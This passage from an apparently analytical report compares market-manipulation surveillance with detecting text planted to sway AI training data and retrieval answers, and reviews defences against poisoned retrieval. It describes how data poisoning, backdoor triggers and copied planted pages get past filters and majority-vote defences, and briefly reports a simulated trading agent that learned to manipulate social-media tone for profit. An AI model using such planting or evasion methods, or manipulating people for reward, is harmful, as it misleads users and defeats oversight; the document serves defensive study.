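2. Software looks for known patterns, such as an account that buys and sells the same amount, or a very large order that disappears after a trade on the other side.
3. Analysts check related markets, because a trader may place false orders in one and profit in another.
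4. They replay what happened and look for an innocent explanation, such as a news report.
5. If they find none, the firm reports its suspicion to the regulator.
6. The regulator uses its legal powers to identify the owner and obtain further evidence.

The later steps matter because the patterns in step 2 are often innocent. Li, Polukarov and Ventre (2023) examined complete order records from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, in *Detecting Financial Market Manipulation with Statistical Physics Tools*. They found that traders eventually cancelled about 98.6% of the orders that entered the order book. If one order in a thousand were a spoof, and spoofers cancelled all of theirs, only about 0.1% of cancelled orders would be spoofs. An alert therefore needs further evidence, such as a profitable trade on the other side just before the cancellation.

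Even with all this, manipulation can last for years. *Detecting and Triaging Spoofing using Temporal Convolutional Networks* (Kularatnam and Stathaki, 2024) mentions a $25 million fine against Merrill Lynch Commodities in 2019 for spoofing and manipulation over six years.

### Finding wash trades with and without account data

Cong and colleagues tested whether real customers had made the trades recorded on 29 cryptocurrency exchanges from July to November 2019. They had no account data and relied on the sizes of the trades. They treated exchanges licensed by New York State as regulated and used them as the benchmark.

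One of their three tests uses Benford's law, which describes how often each digit from 1 to 9 comes first in many natural collections of numbers:

share of numbers that start with digit d = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

About 30% of trade sizes should start with 1 and under 5% with 9. A program that picked sizes evenly between 1 and 10 would produce each first digit about 11% of the time. Another test checks for round numbers, because people tend to trade amounts like 100 or 500 units and programs don't. The last test checks whether very large trades become rarer at the rate seen in other markets. The regulated exchanges showed the expected patterns. The better-known unregulated exchanges failed more than 20% of the tests, and the more obscure ones failed more than 60%.

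The researchers then used round numbers to estimate how much of the volume was fake:

fake volume = unrounded volume − (normal ratio of unrounded to rounded volume × rounded volume)

Suppose that on regulated exchanges, two coins are traded in unrounded amounts for every coin traded in round amounts. If an unregulated exchange reports 100 coins traded in round amounts and 900 in unrounded amounts, only 200 of those 900 would be expected, so the other 700, or 70% of the total volume, look fake. Cong and colleagues used this approach to estimate that wash trading made up 77.5% of the volume on the average unregulated exchange.

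The estimate depends on the ratio. If the exchange in the example had more customers who trade by computer and its true ratio were four, only 500 coins would be fake. The researchers checked this in several ways, and later work on leaked records from Mt. Gox, a defunct exchange, found individual traders filling their own orders. But the researchers' method estimates how much of an exchange's volume is fake, and they say it was never meant to identify a specific wash trade.

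That requires knowing who traded. Mongardini and Mei (2025), in *A Midsummer Meme's Dream*, studied meme coins, cryptocurrencies based on jokes and internet trends. They collected 34,988 coins and focused on 707 whose price had more than doubled in three months. Their first screen, which needed only prices and volumes, found 3,264 cases where a coin's volume rose by more than 500% in a day while its price moved by less than 5%.

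They then looked at the wallets, the numbered accounts behind the trades. They kept a case if a wallet had bought and sold almost the same amount that day, if nearly all the volume came from wallets that both bought and sold, or if the same wallets turned up every time the coin looked suspicious. Of the 3,264 cases, 1,014 passed, affecting 282 coins, and a single wallet accounted for about half of them. The other 2,250 were not necessarily honest, but without the wallet data they would have looked as suspicious as the rest. The 1,014 cases are not all certain either, since a professional who stands ready to buy and sell all day can also end up with matching totals.

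The study's best-known figure, from its abstract, is that 82.6% of the 707 coins showed extensive use of artificial growth strategies. This includes coins that the researchers flagged only for warning signs such as ten wallets holding more than 30% of the supply, which makes manipulation easier but does not show that it happened. Counting only wash trading and small purchases that sharply raised the price leaves 311 coins, or 44%.

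### Finding pumps in messages and prices

Pump organisers have a weakness that wash traders lack. They need a crowd to buy at the same moment, so they have to tell people when to act. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *PumpSense*, collected 283,017 messages from 39 public Telegram groups known for organising pumps between 2017 and 2023. They read all of them and labelled 2,246 messages that announced the start of a pump. They then trained two detectors on the older messages and tested them on the newest fifth:

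| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Computing time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple word-based model | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.79 | About 9 millionths of a second |
| Larger language model | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 50 thousandths of a second |

The simple model does well because announcements are formulaic. The phrase "minutes left", for example, appeared in 41% of passages with an announcement and 2% of those without. Detection takes a little longer than the computing times because each passage in the main test included the five messages after the one being checked, and the detector would have to wait for them.

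These results apply to groups already known to organise pumps, where just under 1% of messages announced one. The simple model wrongly flags about 0.27% of messages that are not announcements. If only one message in 10,000 were an announcement, as might be the case across a wider range of Telegram groups, its precision would drop from 71% to about 3% at the same error rates. The researchers therefore suggest starting from known groups and following their links to new ones.

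Another approach uses price and trading volume to identify suspicious posts. In *Detecting Pump&Dump Stock Market Manipulation from Online Forums*, Nam and Skillicorn (2023) collected 18,555 posts from two Reddit communities about very cheap shares. They labelled a post as part of a pump-and-dump if the share's price and volume then rose more than two standard deviations above their average for the previous five days, and the price later fell sharply. They then trained models to recognise the language of the labelled posts.

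Their abstract reports an accuracy of 85% and an F1 score of 62%. The accuracy is unimpressive, because a program that labelled every post honest would have been right 84% of the time. The F1 score is more informative, but it measures how well language predicts a certain price movement, so an honest post about a share that rose and fell for other reasons would count as manipulation.

*AIMM* (Neela, 2025) combines social and price data into one daily risk score for each share. The idea is sensible, but the evaluation is too weak to support it. It covers 33 days of trading across various shares, and Neela labelled only three of those days as manipulated. At the default threshold, the system flagged none of the three. Historical Reddit data was unavailable, so Neela generated artificial social data to match published descriptions of manipulation, which makes the manipulation easier to detect.

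*AIMM* also contradicts itself. It says the system warned about GameStop 22 days before the share's peak in January 2021, with scores above 0.55, but then gives 0.45 as the highest score that month. It reports an AUROC of 0.99, but in another table a single threshold separates all three manipulated days from all 30 normal ones, which would require an AUROC of exactly 1. The paper therefore provides no reliable evidence that combining social and price data works.

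### Matching market patterns to web patterns

None of these studies tested a market detector on text planted for AI systems, so the comparison below is based on reasoning, not test results. Pacheco and colleagues came closest, but they applied a method in the opposite direction, using a general technique for finding coordinated accounts to look for groups promoting cryptocurrencies.

Circular trades resemble reciprocal votes, stars and links. The GitHub accounts that starred one another's game-cheat pages created an appearance of demand, much as wash traders do. The incentives match too. Cong and colleagues estimated that an exchange with 70% fake volume gains 46 places in a popular ranking. Mongardini and Mei suspect that some coins used wash trading to qualify for a listing, just as a project might buy stars to pass a dataset filter.

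But reciprocity is weaker evidence on the web. Someone who repeatedly buys and sells the same coin at the same price pays fees and gains nothing from the trades, so he must have another reason to make them. Two bloggers who link to each other may just like each other's work, and they pay nothing to link. A detector therefore also has to look for other signs, such as an unusually densely linked group or the lockstep timing that exposed fake stars.

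Spoofed orders resemble false Wikipedia edits timed to be live when a snapshot copies the article, because both need to be visible only briefly to work. However, a spoofer cancels his own orders, while other editors usually undo a false edit. Most cancelled orders are honest, and most undone edits have nothing to do with snapshots.

Timing could separate them. Suppose an account made 20 edits in a month, and three of them came within the ten minutes before the snapshot reached the edited article. Ten minutes is about 0.02% of a month, so three such edits would be very hard to explain by chance. Wikipedia publishes its edit history, so it is one of the few places on the web where an outsider could reconstruct the sequence of events as a market analyst does.

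A burst of coordinated praise for a product resembles the price rise in a pump-and-dump, but no sell-off follows it. Mongardini and Mei counted a rise as a pump-and-dump only if the price then fell by more than 30% and trading dried up. Someone selling vitamins wants the praise to last, so a detector has only the rise to work with, and a successful new product would also produce one.

Cong and colleagues' tests may be the most useful for outsiders, because they don't require account data. Researchers could compare a GitHub project's daily star counts with those of similar projects that they trust. They would first have to establish what honest counts look like, and they have no reason to assume that stars follow the same statistical laws as trade sizes. Text datasets usually have no such counts to compare.

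### Five premises

Market surveillance relies on complete records, persistent identities, one measurable outcome, labelled cases and a profit that investigators can trace. Platforms have some of these, but a developer with only a text dataset has almost none.

| Premise | Regulator of a share market | Platform | Developer with a text dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete records | Largely holds | Holds on its own site | Fails |
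| Persistent identity | Holds, with help from brokers | Holds for accounts, but not for people | Fails, except for web domains |
| One measurable outcome | Holds: the price | Partly holds: votes and ranking | Fails before training |
| Labelled cases | Partly holds | Partly holds | Mostly fails |
| Traceable profit | Often holds | Seldom holds | Fails |

Market surveillance relies on complete records, which web crawls don't provide. A cancelled order remains in the audit trail, but a comment that someone posts and deletes between two crawls leaves nothing in Common Crawl. Mongardini and Mei's results suggest that missing records can make cases much harder to confirm. Their price and volume screen alone produced more than three times as many cases as they could support with wallet records. A platform can keep deleted comments and votes, but it has no record of what the same people do on other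 sites. The web has nothing like the Consolidated Audit Trail, and building an equivalent would be difficult. The SEC expected the trail to cost about $56 million a year, but the exchanges and FINRA initially approved a 2025 budget of more than $248 million.

**Persistent identity.** A username identifies a person less reliably than a brokerage account does. Pacheco and colleagues explain that Twitter usernames can pass from one account to another, so an old post praising @kittie may lead to a stranger's profile. The platform has each account's permanent ID number, but an archived page may show only the username. Even the platform may be unable to identify the person behind an account, and a manipulator can easily open new ones. Cryptocurrency has the same problem. Mongardini and Mei found eight coins in which newly created wallets held more than 30% of the supply, possibly to disguise a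 single owner.

Regulators don't need everyone's name in the main record. Between 2020 and January 2026, the SEC allowed the exchanges to remove names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers from the audit trail, partly out of concern for privacy. The SEC says regulators have therefore continued to rely on other sources, including a system for requesting records from brokers. This supports the idea that a platform could give researchers consistent codes instead of usernames. However, a developer who found a suspicious group would have no legal power to learn who was behind it.

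A pump succeeds only if it raises the share price, which everyone who trades the share can see. Nam and Skillicorn could therefore use prices to decide which posts to examine. A campaign for a vitamin brand has no single measure of success. It might aim for votes, a higher search ranking, mentions in AI answers or sales, and one can rise without the others. A platform can measure votes and ranking, and the operator of an AI search system can measure mentions. A developer collecting training data has no outcome to measure until the model exists, and by then the text has already affected it.

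Finance is less far ahead in labelled cases than it may seem. It has some excellent ones, such as the Canadian exchange Coinsquare, which admitted in 2020 to about 840,000 wash trades. But Li and colleagues had no confirmed spoofing in their data, so they inserted artificial orders to check their method. Kularatnam and Stathaki labelled their data with one algorithm and tested their model against a slightly different algorithm. The model's 91% accuracy therefore measures agreement with an algorithm, and they call their results preliminary. Platforms are similarly limited to the accounts they happened to catch, and developers have mostly simulated campaigns.

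Trading records show who bought before a pump and sold near the peak. Someone who pays an agency to praise a vitamin profits through ordinary sales, which look the same whether customers came from a planted comment or a television advertisement. A platform might see a link with a seller's referral code, but not usually the payment to the agency. Manipulation is easier to detect when the posts and the money are in one record, as they were in Byrd's simulated stock market. He let a program choose both its trades and the tone of its social media posts, and rewarded it only for increases in the value of its holdings. The program learned to manipulate the tone to increase its profit. Byrd could see this because he controlled both the market and the posts, but in a real case the posts would be on a platform and the trades in a broker's records.

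### How the goal changes the answer

Market methods transfer best when the manipulator is trying to move a market. If someone plants posts so that AI systems will recommend a coin, the coin still has a market price and the manipulator still has to sell to profit. Investigators can use PumpSense to look for the announcement and trading records to look for the profit. This does not help a developer who has only the posts, but an exchange or regulator could tell the developer which posts to examine.

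Platforms have the best records of product promotion, but those records don't include payments. A regulator with powers over advertising might obtain the payment records, but a platform usually has to decide without them.

In political campaigns, profit does not depend on success. The operator of the Pravda sites may be paid per article regardless of the effect on public opinion, so there may be no financial gain that grows with the campaign's influence. Comparing records across sites can still reveal who built them, as it did for the Pravda sites, but tracing the payments would require the client's bank records.

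A backdoor fits worst. Until someone uses the trigger, there is no change in popularity, price or behaviour for surveillance to notice.

Manipulation done as a joke or protest has no profit to trace, but *PumpSense* suggests another way to find it. The organisers often recruit in public, as pump organisers do, so a detector could monitor their communities for new false stories. The same approach might find advertisements that offer gifts for GitHub stars. It would not find an agency that instructs its employees in private.

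### An event study of a burst of praise

Financial researchers use event studies to estimate how much an event, such as a company announcement, moved a share price. They compare the price after the event with the price they would have expected without it. The same reasoning can help the operator of an AI search system decide whether a burst of comments changed the system's answers.

Every day the operator asks its system the same 200 questions about supplements and counts how many answers name each brand. On 10 June, thirty comments praising one vitamin brand appear on Reddit within an hour. The brand appeared in an average of 10 answers a day over the previous five days (8, 11, 10, 9 and 12), and it appears in an average of 40 a day over the next four.

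A rule like Nam and Skillicorn's would put the limit at two standard deviations above the earlier average, which is about 13 answers. The brand is far above it. But suppose a newspaper also published a popular article about vitamin D on 10 June, and people began to discuss every brand more. The operator therefore needs a control group, so it also counts 19 similar brands that had no burst of comments:

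| | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoted brand | 10 | 40 | +30 |
| Typical brand in the control group | 10 | 15 | +5 |

estimated effect = change for the promoted brand − change for the control group

estimated effect = 30 − 5 = 25 answers a day

The article explains about 5 of the 30 additional mentions, and the burst may explain the other 25. The control group also shows why the simple rule is risky. If the other brands' earlier counts varied as much as the promoted brand's, a typical brand among them would also have exceeded the limit of 13, and the operator would have suspected most of these brands.

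To see whether 25 could be a coincidence, the operator can calculate the change for each of the 19 other brands as if it had been the promoted one. If the burst had made no difference and the brands were otherwise comparable, the promoted brand would have had a 1 in 20 chance of showing the largest change. With only four control brands, that chance would be 1 in 5, so even a large rise would be weak evidence.

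The choice of control brands can bias the result. An answer has room for only a few recommendations, so the promoted brand may have pushed some of the others out. If the others would have risen to 17 without it, the true effect is 23, not 25. The operator could use fish oil brands instead, since they compete less directly, but the vitamin D article would not have affected them in the same way. It would make sense to try both groups and see whether the estimates agree.

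The operator must also choose the date without looking at the outcome. Here the date comes from the burst on Reddit, and the outcome is measured in the AI answers. If the operator had searched the answers for a sudden rise and then looked for comments from the same day, it would almost always have found some. An earlier campaign could instead make the estimate too low. If the agency had been posting quietly since May, the average of 10 would already be too high.

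A developer of training data could not run this study. The whole episode would fall between two monthly crawls of the page, and text extraction would remove the posting times. The developer would see the outcome only when the next model came out, mixed with the effects of every other change to the data and training.

With retrieval, the operator can ask the same 200 questions again with the thirty comments removed from the search results, whereas market regulators cannot rerun a day's trading without the suspicious orders. The operator should run both versions several times because the answers vary. If the brand still appears in about 40 answers, the comments probably did not directly cause the increase, although they may have led other people to write about the brand. If the number falls back to about 15, they probably did. The operator still cannot tell from either result whether thirty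 customers or one agency wrote the comments.

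## What to do with data that looks manipulated

The operator in the vitamin example may never learn whether thirty customers or one agency wrote the comments, but it still has to decide whether its AI system should use them. Waiting for proof will let a lot of planted text through, and deleting everything suspicious will also remove comments from honest customers.

### When to remove a comment

Let p be the probability that a comment is manipulated, M the loss from keeping it if it is, and U the loss from dropping it if it is good. Keeping the comment has an expected loss of p × M, and removing it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × U. Removal is therefore the better choice when:

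(1 − p) × U < p × M

Solving for p gives the removal rule:

p > U / (U + M)

A planted restaurant tip may lead someone to a mediocre dinner, but honest tips are the reason people ask. If losing a good tip is twice as bad as passing on a planted one, U is 2 and M is 1, so the operator should remove a tip only if it is more than 67% likely to be planted. A planted comment about how much of a supplement to take could injure someone, and official guidance can often replace an honest comment. If M is 19 times U, the operator should remove a comment if it is more than 5% likely to be planted.

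In the earlier example of 10,000 comments, half of those the detector flagged were planted. At that precision, the operator should keep flagged restaurant tips and remove flagged medical advice. When planted comments were so rare that precision fell to 9%, removing flagged medical advice would still be right, although the operator would delete 91 honest comments for every 9 planted ones.

The values of U and M are judgements, and U is not always low in medicine, because a comment may be the first report of a side effect. Companies are also likely to set U too low, because a planted answer embarrasses them, while a wrongful removal harms the person who wrote the comment and the users who never see it.

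The rule also needs a probability, which most detectors don't provide. A similarity of 0.9 between two accounts doesn't mean they are 90% likely to be fake. The operator could have people check a sample of comments with similar scores and use the share they find to be manipulated as the probability. That share would apply only to similar data, since it depends on the base rate of manipulation.

In training data, a single comment hardly changes a model, so its U and M are both close to zero. The developer should instead apply the rule to groups, such as 250 documents with the same odd string or 200 copies of a vitamin article.

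### Alternatives to removal

A human reviewer can avoid both kinds of loss. If reviewers were always right, a review would be worth up to the smaller of p × M and (1 − p) × U. With the medical values (U = 1, M = 19), that is 0.95 if p is 5%, but only 0.5 if p is 50% and 0.02 if p is 0.1%. Reviewers should therefore spend their time on comments near the removal threshold rather than the most suspicious ones. In practice, reviewers make mistakes, especially if they see only the text.

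Delaying the use of new comments gives moderators time to act before a comment has any effect. Waiting a week before using new comments about restaurants would do users little harm, but the same delay would make a system useless for breaking news. Training already takes months, so a developer can easily wait another month.

Developers can also give suspicious text a lower weight by sampling it less often during training. Lowering the weight works less well in retrieval, where a single comment in a long thread can change an answer. Ranking a suspicious page lower helps only if the page drops far enough that the model never receives it.

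The remaining option is to warn the model. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave four models false claims about invented people, supported by one or more news reports. Some prompts included a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. The table shows the share of false claims each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies and the note |
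|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 (14 billion weights) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The note made no significant difference to the two small models, but it led Gemini 2.5 Pro to reject every claim, including the true ones. Three copies of a report provide about as much evidence as one, so the note should only have brought Gemini's acceptance rate back to about 64%.

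Newer models can also follow such an instruction too strictly. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested models on puzzles whose correct probability could be calculated exactly. Each puzzle had two sources with three reports each, and one version of the prompt told the model to count each source only once. In the 744 puzzles where reports from the same source erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction every time, which made their answers worse because they ignored useful evidence. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction hurt when the reports were independent and helped when they were exact copies. An operator would therefore have to test a warning on its own model, with the kind of duplication it expects.

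### Counting pages that depend on each other

The operator can instead discount dependent pages before the model sees them. Suppose n pages each estimate the same quantity, their errors have the same variance, and the errors of any two pages have a correlation of c. The variance of their average is:

variance of one page × (1 + (n − 1)c) / n

With independent pages, the variance would simply be that of one page divided by n. The dependent pages are therefore worth as much as this number of independent ones:

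effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

Fifty pages with a correlation of 0.9 count as 50 / 45.1, or about 1.1 independent pages. Publishing another thousand would hardly help a manipulator, because the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation. With a correlation of 0.1, the fifty pages would count as about 8.5.

Shao and colleagues credit the formula to the decision theorists Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) shows that it is exact if the errors follow a normal distribution with equal variances and correlations. For claims that are simply true or false, it is only an approximation. In the puzzles, three agreeing reports from one source were worth 1.70 independent reports at a correlation of 0.3, compared with 1.88 under the formula. At a correlation of 0.6, they were worth 1.27, compared with 1.36.

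The correlation that matters is between the pages' errors, not their wording. Suppose fact-checkers have tested 100 claims that two sites both reported, and each site was wrong about ten. Independent sites would share about one mistake. If these two share nine, their correlation is:

c = (0.09 − 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.89

Few sites have had that many claims checked, so the operator would usually have to guess c from shared ownership, agency credits or copied passages. Similar wording alone is a poor guide. Bara tested a program that estimates how many original sources a set of reports came from by grouping similar ones. Changing how the reports were written shifted the estimate by 1.4 on average, while quadrupling the true number of sources shifted it by only 0.04.

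An average correlation can also hide an independent source. Suppose 49 pages are exact copies of one another and one page is independent. The average correlation across all pairs is 0.96, and the formula gives an effective number of 1.04, although there are two sources. The operator should therefore group the copies first and count each group once. Past errors also can't reveal new collusion. Two review sites that have been honest and independent for years would still have a low correlation on the day they both accept money to praise the same vitamin.

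Metales and colleagues tested the grouping approach. They found that at least 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy at another outlet, mostly because of news agencies, shared ownership and syndication. They then simulated a model that keeps learning from news reports while a second model judges which claims to believe. When the judge saw only one report from each group of copies, the share of copied lies it accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, depending on the judge. But the share of true claims it accepted also fell, by up to 4.2 points.

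Their attempt to count groups without a judge went badly. The rule accepted any claim reported by two separate groups. The copy detector recognised 92% of lightly edited copies, so with ten copies of a lie, the chance of missing at least one was:

1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 57%

Each missed copy looked like a second source, so the rule accepted 57% of the copied lies. A manipulator could defeat the rule by publishing more copies.

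The detector recognised none of the copies that a language model had reworded. To catch those, Metales and colleagues measured what share of the names, dates, numbers and quotations in a report were missing from an earlier report on the same subject. Independent journalists usually add new details, while a rewritten copy keeps the old ones. The researchers treated a report as a copy if less than 40% of these details were new. This caught 91% of phi4's rewrites, or 74% when phi4 also invented details, and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. But the method recognised only 17% of the cases in which journalists had separately written up the same agency story or press release, and it can't detect sources that agree on a lie without copying each other.

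### Defences that compare answers across pages

Some retrieval defences check whether the retrieved pages agree with each other and discard those that don't. These defences differ in how they measure agreement and how many bad pages they can tolerate.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer the question separately from each page. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system keeps the largest set of pages whose answers are consistent. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked pages, which are harder to manipulate. The mathematical guarantee assumes that at most a fifth of the pages are bad and that the second model usually notices when a bad page contradicts a good one. The second assumption is reasonable for a question with one right answer, but a planted recommendation for Sol Azteca doesn't contradict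 a genuine recommendation for another Austin restaurant.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) forms every possible group of a fixed number of pages and represents the meaning of each group as a list of numbers. It then chooses a group from the middle of the tightest cluster that contains more than half of all groups. In one test with 20% of the retrieved texts poisoned, the system gave the attacker's answer 1% of the time and the correct answer 71% of the time. Its guarantee holds only if more than half of the groups are clean, meaning they contain no manipulated pages. Eight pages, for example, form 56 groups of three. One manipulated page leaves 35 clean groups, but two leave only 20, which is fewer than half.

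Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, measure how each page changes the internal state of a separate language model that has read the question, and discard pages that change it in an unusual direction. They assume that fewer than half of the pages are bad. These are their results for one dataset of factual questions, using Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and one poisoned page out of ten:

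| Defence | Correct without an attack | Correct under attack | Attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 56% | 38% |
| RobustRAG | 67% | 68% | 6% |
| AstuteRAG | 80% | 71% | 14% |
| TrustRAG | 81% | 80% | 9% |
| RAGSentinel | 71% | 68% | 3% |

RobustRAG takes a majority vote among answers based on separate pages, while AstuteRAG and TrustRAG compare the pages with what the model learned in training. RAGSentinel was the best at blocking the attacker's answer, but TrustRAG gave more correct answers with and without an attack. RAGSentinel is the better choice only if a planted answer does much more harm than an ordinary mistake, as it might in medicine. The test used 100 questions, so the gap between 3% and 6% is only a few answers. In a test with another model, RAGSentinel gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one when four or more of the ten pages were poisoned.

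All of these defences work only when honest pages outnumber planted ones, so they fail in a data void like the one around the Cactus Gravity Protocol, where every page was planted. Copying can also create a false majority. If six of ten pages repeat one planted article and the other four are independent, the planted answer wins six to four, but it would lose four to one if the copies were first grouped and counted as one.

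Having several AI agents vote doesn't help if they all read the same material. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents with a shared feed still accepted rumours more than half the time under majority voting. The same was true when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions.

### Three changes to the training pipeline

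Graf and colleagues propose that developers handle comments separately from the rest of a page, treat pages that anyone can edit with more caution, and compare each page with earlier crawls. They don't report testing any of these changes.

Handling comments separately is the most useful of the three, because current filters score only whole pages. If the extraction tool labelled comments, the developer could delete or filter them and keep the article. Few crawled pages have a comment section, so deleting all comments would leave most pages unchanged. Deletion would do more damage on forums, where the comments are the main content, so labelling comments is better than deleting them everywhere.

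A developer could give less weight to pages that anyone can write to. This would sacrifice little data, because less than 1% of crawled pages accept comments without an account. But manipulators would respond by opening accounts or building their own sites. The developer would also need an exception for well-moderated sites like Wikipedia.

A developer can compare crawls and accept a comment only if it is still there at the next one, which gives moderators time to delete planted comments. This is more useful than flagging new comments, since most of those are honest. Suppose 1% of new comments are planted, and within a month moderators delete 60% of those and 5% of the honest ones. Waiting a month would reduce the planted share to about 0.4%. Waiting would not help where nobody moderates the comments.

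### What Reddit and Google do

Reddit uses language models to look for coordinated fake behaviour and artificial hype. According to the website thespacelab.tv, Reddit claims to catch about 25,000 new spam posts and comments a day and to prevent 23 million views of spam. These figures don't show how well the system works, because they leave out the spam it misses and the honest posts and comments it wrongly removes. If 5% of the removals were wrong, Reddit would be deleting 1,250 honest posts and comments a day.

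Google's spam policy covers attempts to manipulate its search engine's AI answers as well as its ordinary rankings. Google updated the policy on 15 May 2026 to clarify that its existing rules applied to AI answers, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). The policy prohibits many manipulation tactics, including buying links, hiding text from visitors, filling an expired domain with unrelated content, and creating several sites to hide mass-produced pages. Automated systems look for violations, and people review some cases. Google may then rank an offending site lower or remove it from the results.

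Under one part of the policy, Google also acts against pages that outsiders place on a well-known site mainly to benefit from its ranking. It notifies the site's owner, who can ask Google to reconsider. For users in the European Economic Area, Google may instead rank such pages separately from the rest of the site. This is a sensible alternative to removal because the pages can still appear in search results, but without the benefit of the site's reputation.

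Google does not state in the policy how often it wrongly penalises a site. The policy also covers only Google Search, so another company's chatbot may still use a page that Google has removed. Google notifies site owners but not commenters, so someone whose honest comment disappears along with a penalised page may never find out why.

### Who pays for mistakes

Wrongful removals do the most damage in languages with little text. Deleting 10,000 honest pages would remove 0.01% of the text in a language with 100 million pages, but a fifth of the text in a language with 50,000. Leaving planted text in is also riskier in small languages, because a manipulator can more easily produce a large share of the text, as Graf and colleagues point out. Since U and M are both higher, the removal threshold may be the same as for English, but human review is worth more. It may also be more necessary, because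 Quan and colleagues warn that their filter could make more mistakes in languages with few resources.

New communities can look much like fake ones. When patients with a rare disease start a forum, the accounts are new, everyone discusses the same subject, members share the same few links, and hardly any other sites link to the forum. A detector might reasonably flag all of this. Delaying use of the forum's data would be better than removing it, because members would have time to build a history.

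Rules that demand confirmation can reject honest reports that have only one source, such as the first customer's report that a vitamin caused a rash. In a simulation, Metales and colleagues varied the share of true claims that came from only one source. A rule that required two separate groups of reports accepted 80% of true claims when 20% of them were single-source, but only 22% when 80% were.

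Moderators also sometimes restrict a whole subject because they can't separate honest posts from planted ones. According to 404 Media, the r/biohackers moderators said they imposed restrictions because of both covert marketing and a flood of interest in peptides and AI. The rules are understandable for volunteers with little time, but they affect honest members as well as sellers.

A developer can at least find out whose honest pages are being removed by mistake by checking random samples of removed pages, separately for each language and type of site. If reviewers find no honest pages among 300 removed pages in one language, the true share of honest pages among all those removed in that language is probably below 1%. A single average for the whole dataset could hide that a filter works well in English but badly in Estonian, or that it has a political imbalance like the one in the Telegram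 experiment.

### Sharing account signals with data buyers

Platforms could prevent many of these mistakes by sharing what they know about accounts. A platform's connection logs can sometimes show that twenty comments came from one person, which a buyer of the data can't tell from the text.

The privacy objection is strongest for the logs. IP addresses and device identifiers can reveal that two accounts belong to the same person, who may have a good reason to keep them apart, such as discussing work under one name and an illness under another. Replacing usernames with codes gives limited protection, because anyone can search for a sentence from a public comment and find the username next to it. A score that wrongly marks an account as probably fake may also remain in buyers' datasets long after the platform has corrected it.

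To avoid counting one person as twenty, a developer who buys the data only needs to know which comments probably came from the same group. The platform could attach a random group code to those comments, with a rough probability that the accounts act together, and keep the logs and its reasons private. It could use new codes for each subject, so that buyers couldn't connect someone's comments about work with those about an illness. It would also have to send corrections, and contracts could require buyers to apply them and forbid attempts to identify anyone.

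Even these codes have drawbacks. Two people who share a computer might get the same code, and a manipulator who bought the data could see which of his accounts the platform had connected. The platform could reduce the second risk by releasing the codes a few months late. That delay would be acceptable for most training, but it would be too long for retrieval, so there the platform would have to remove the comments or lower their ranking itself.
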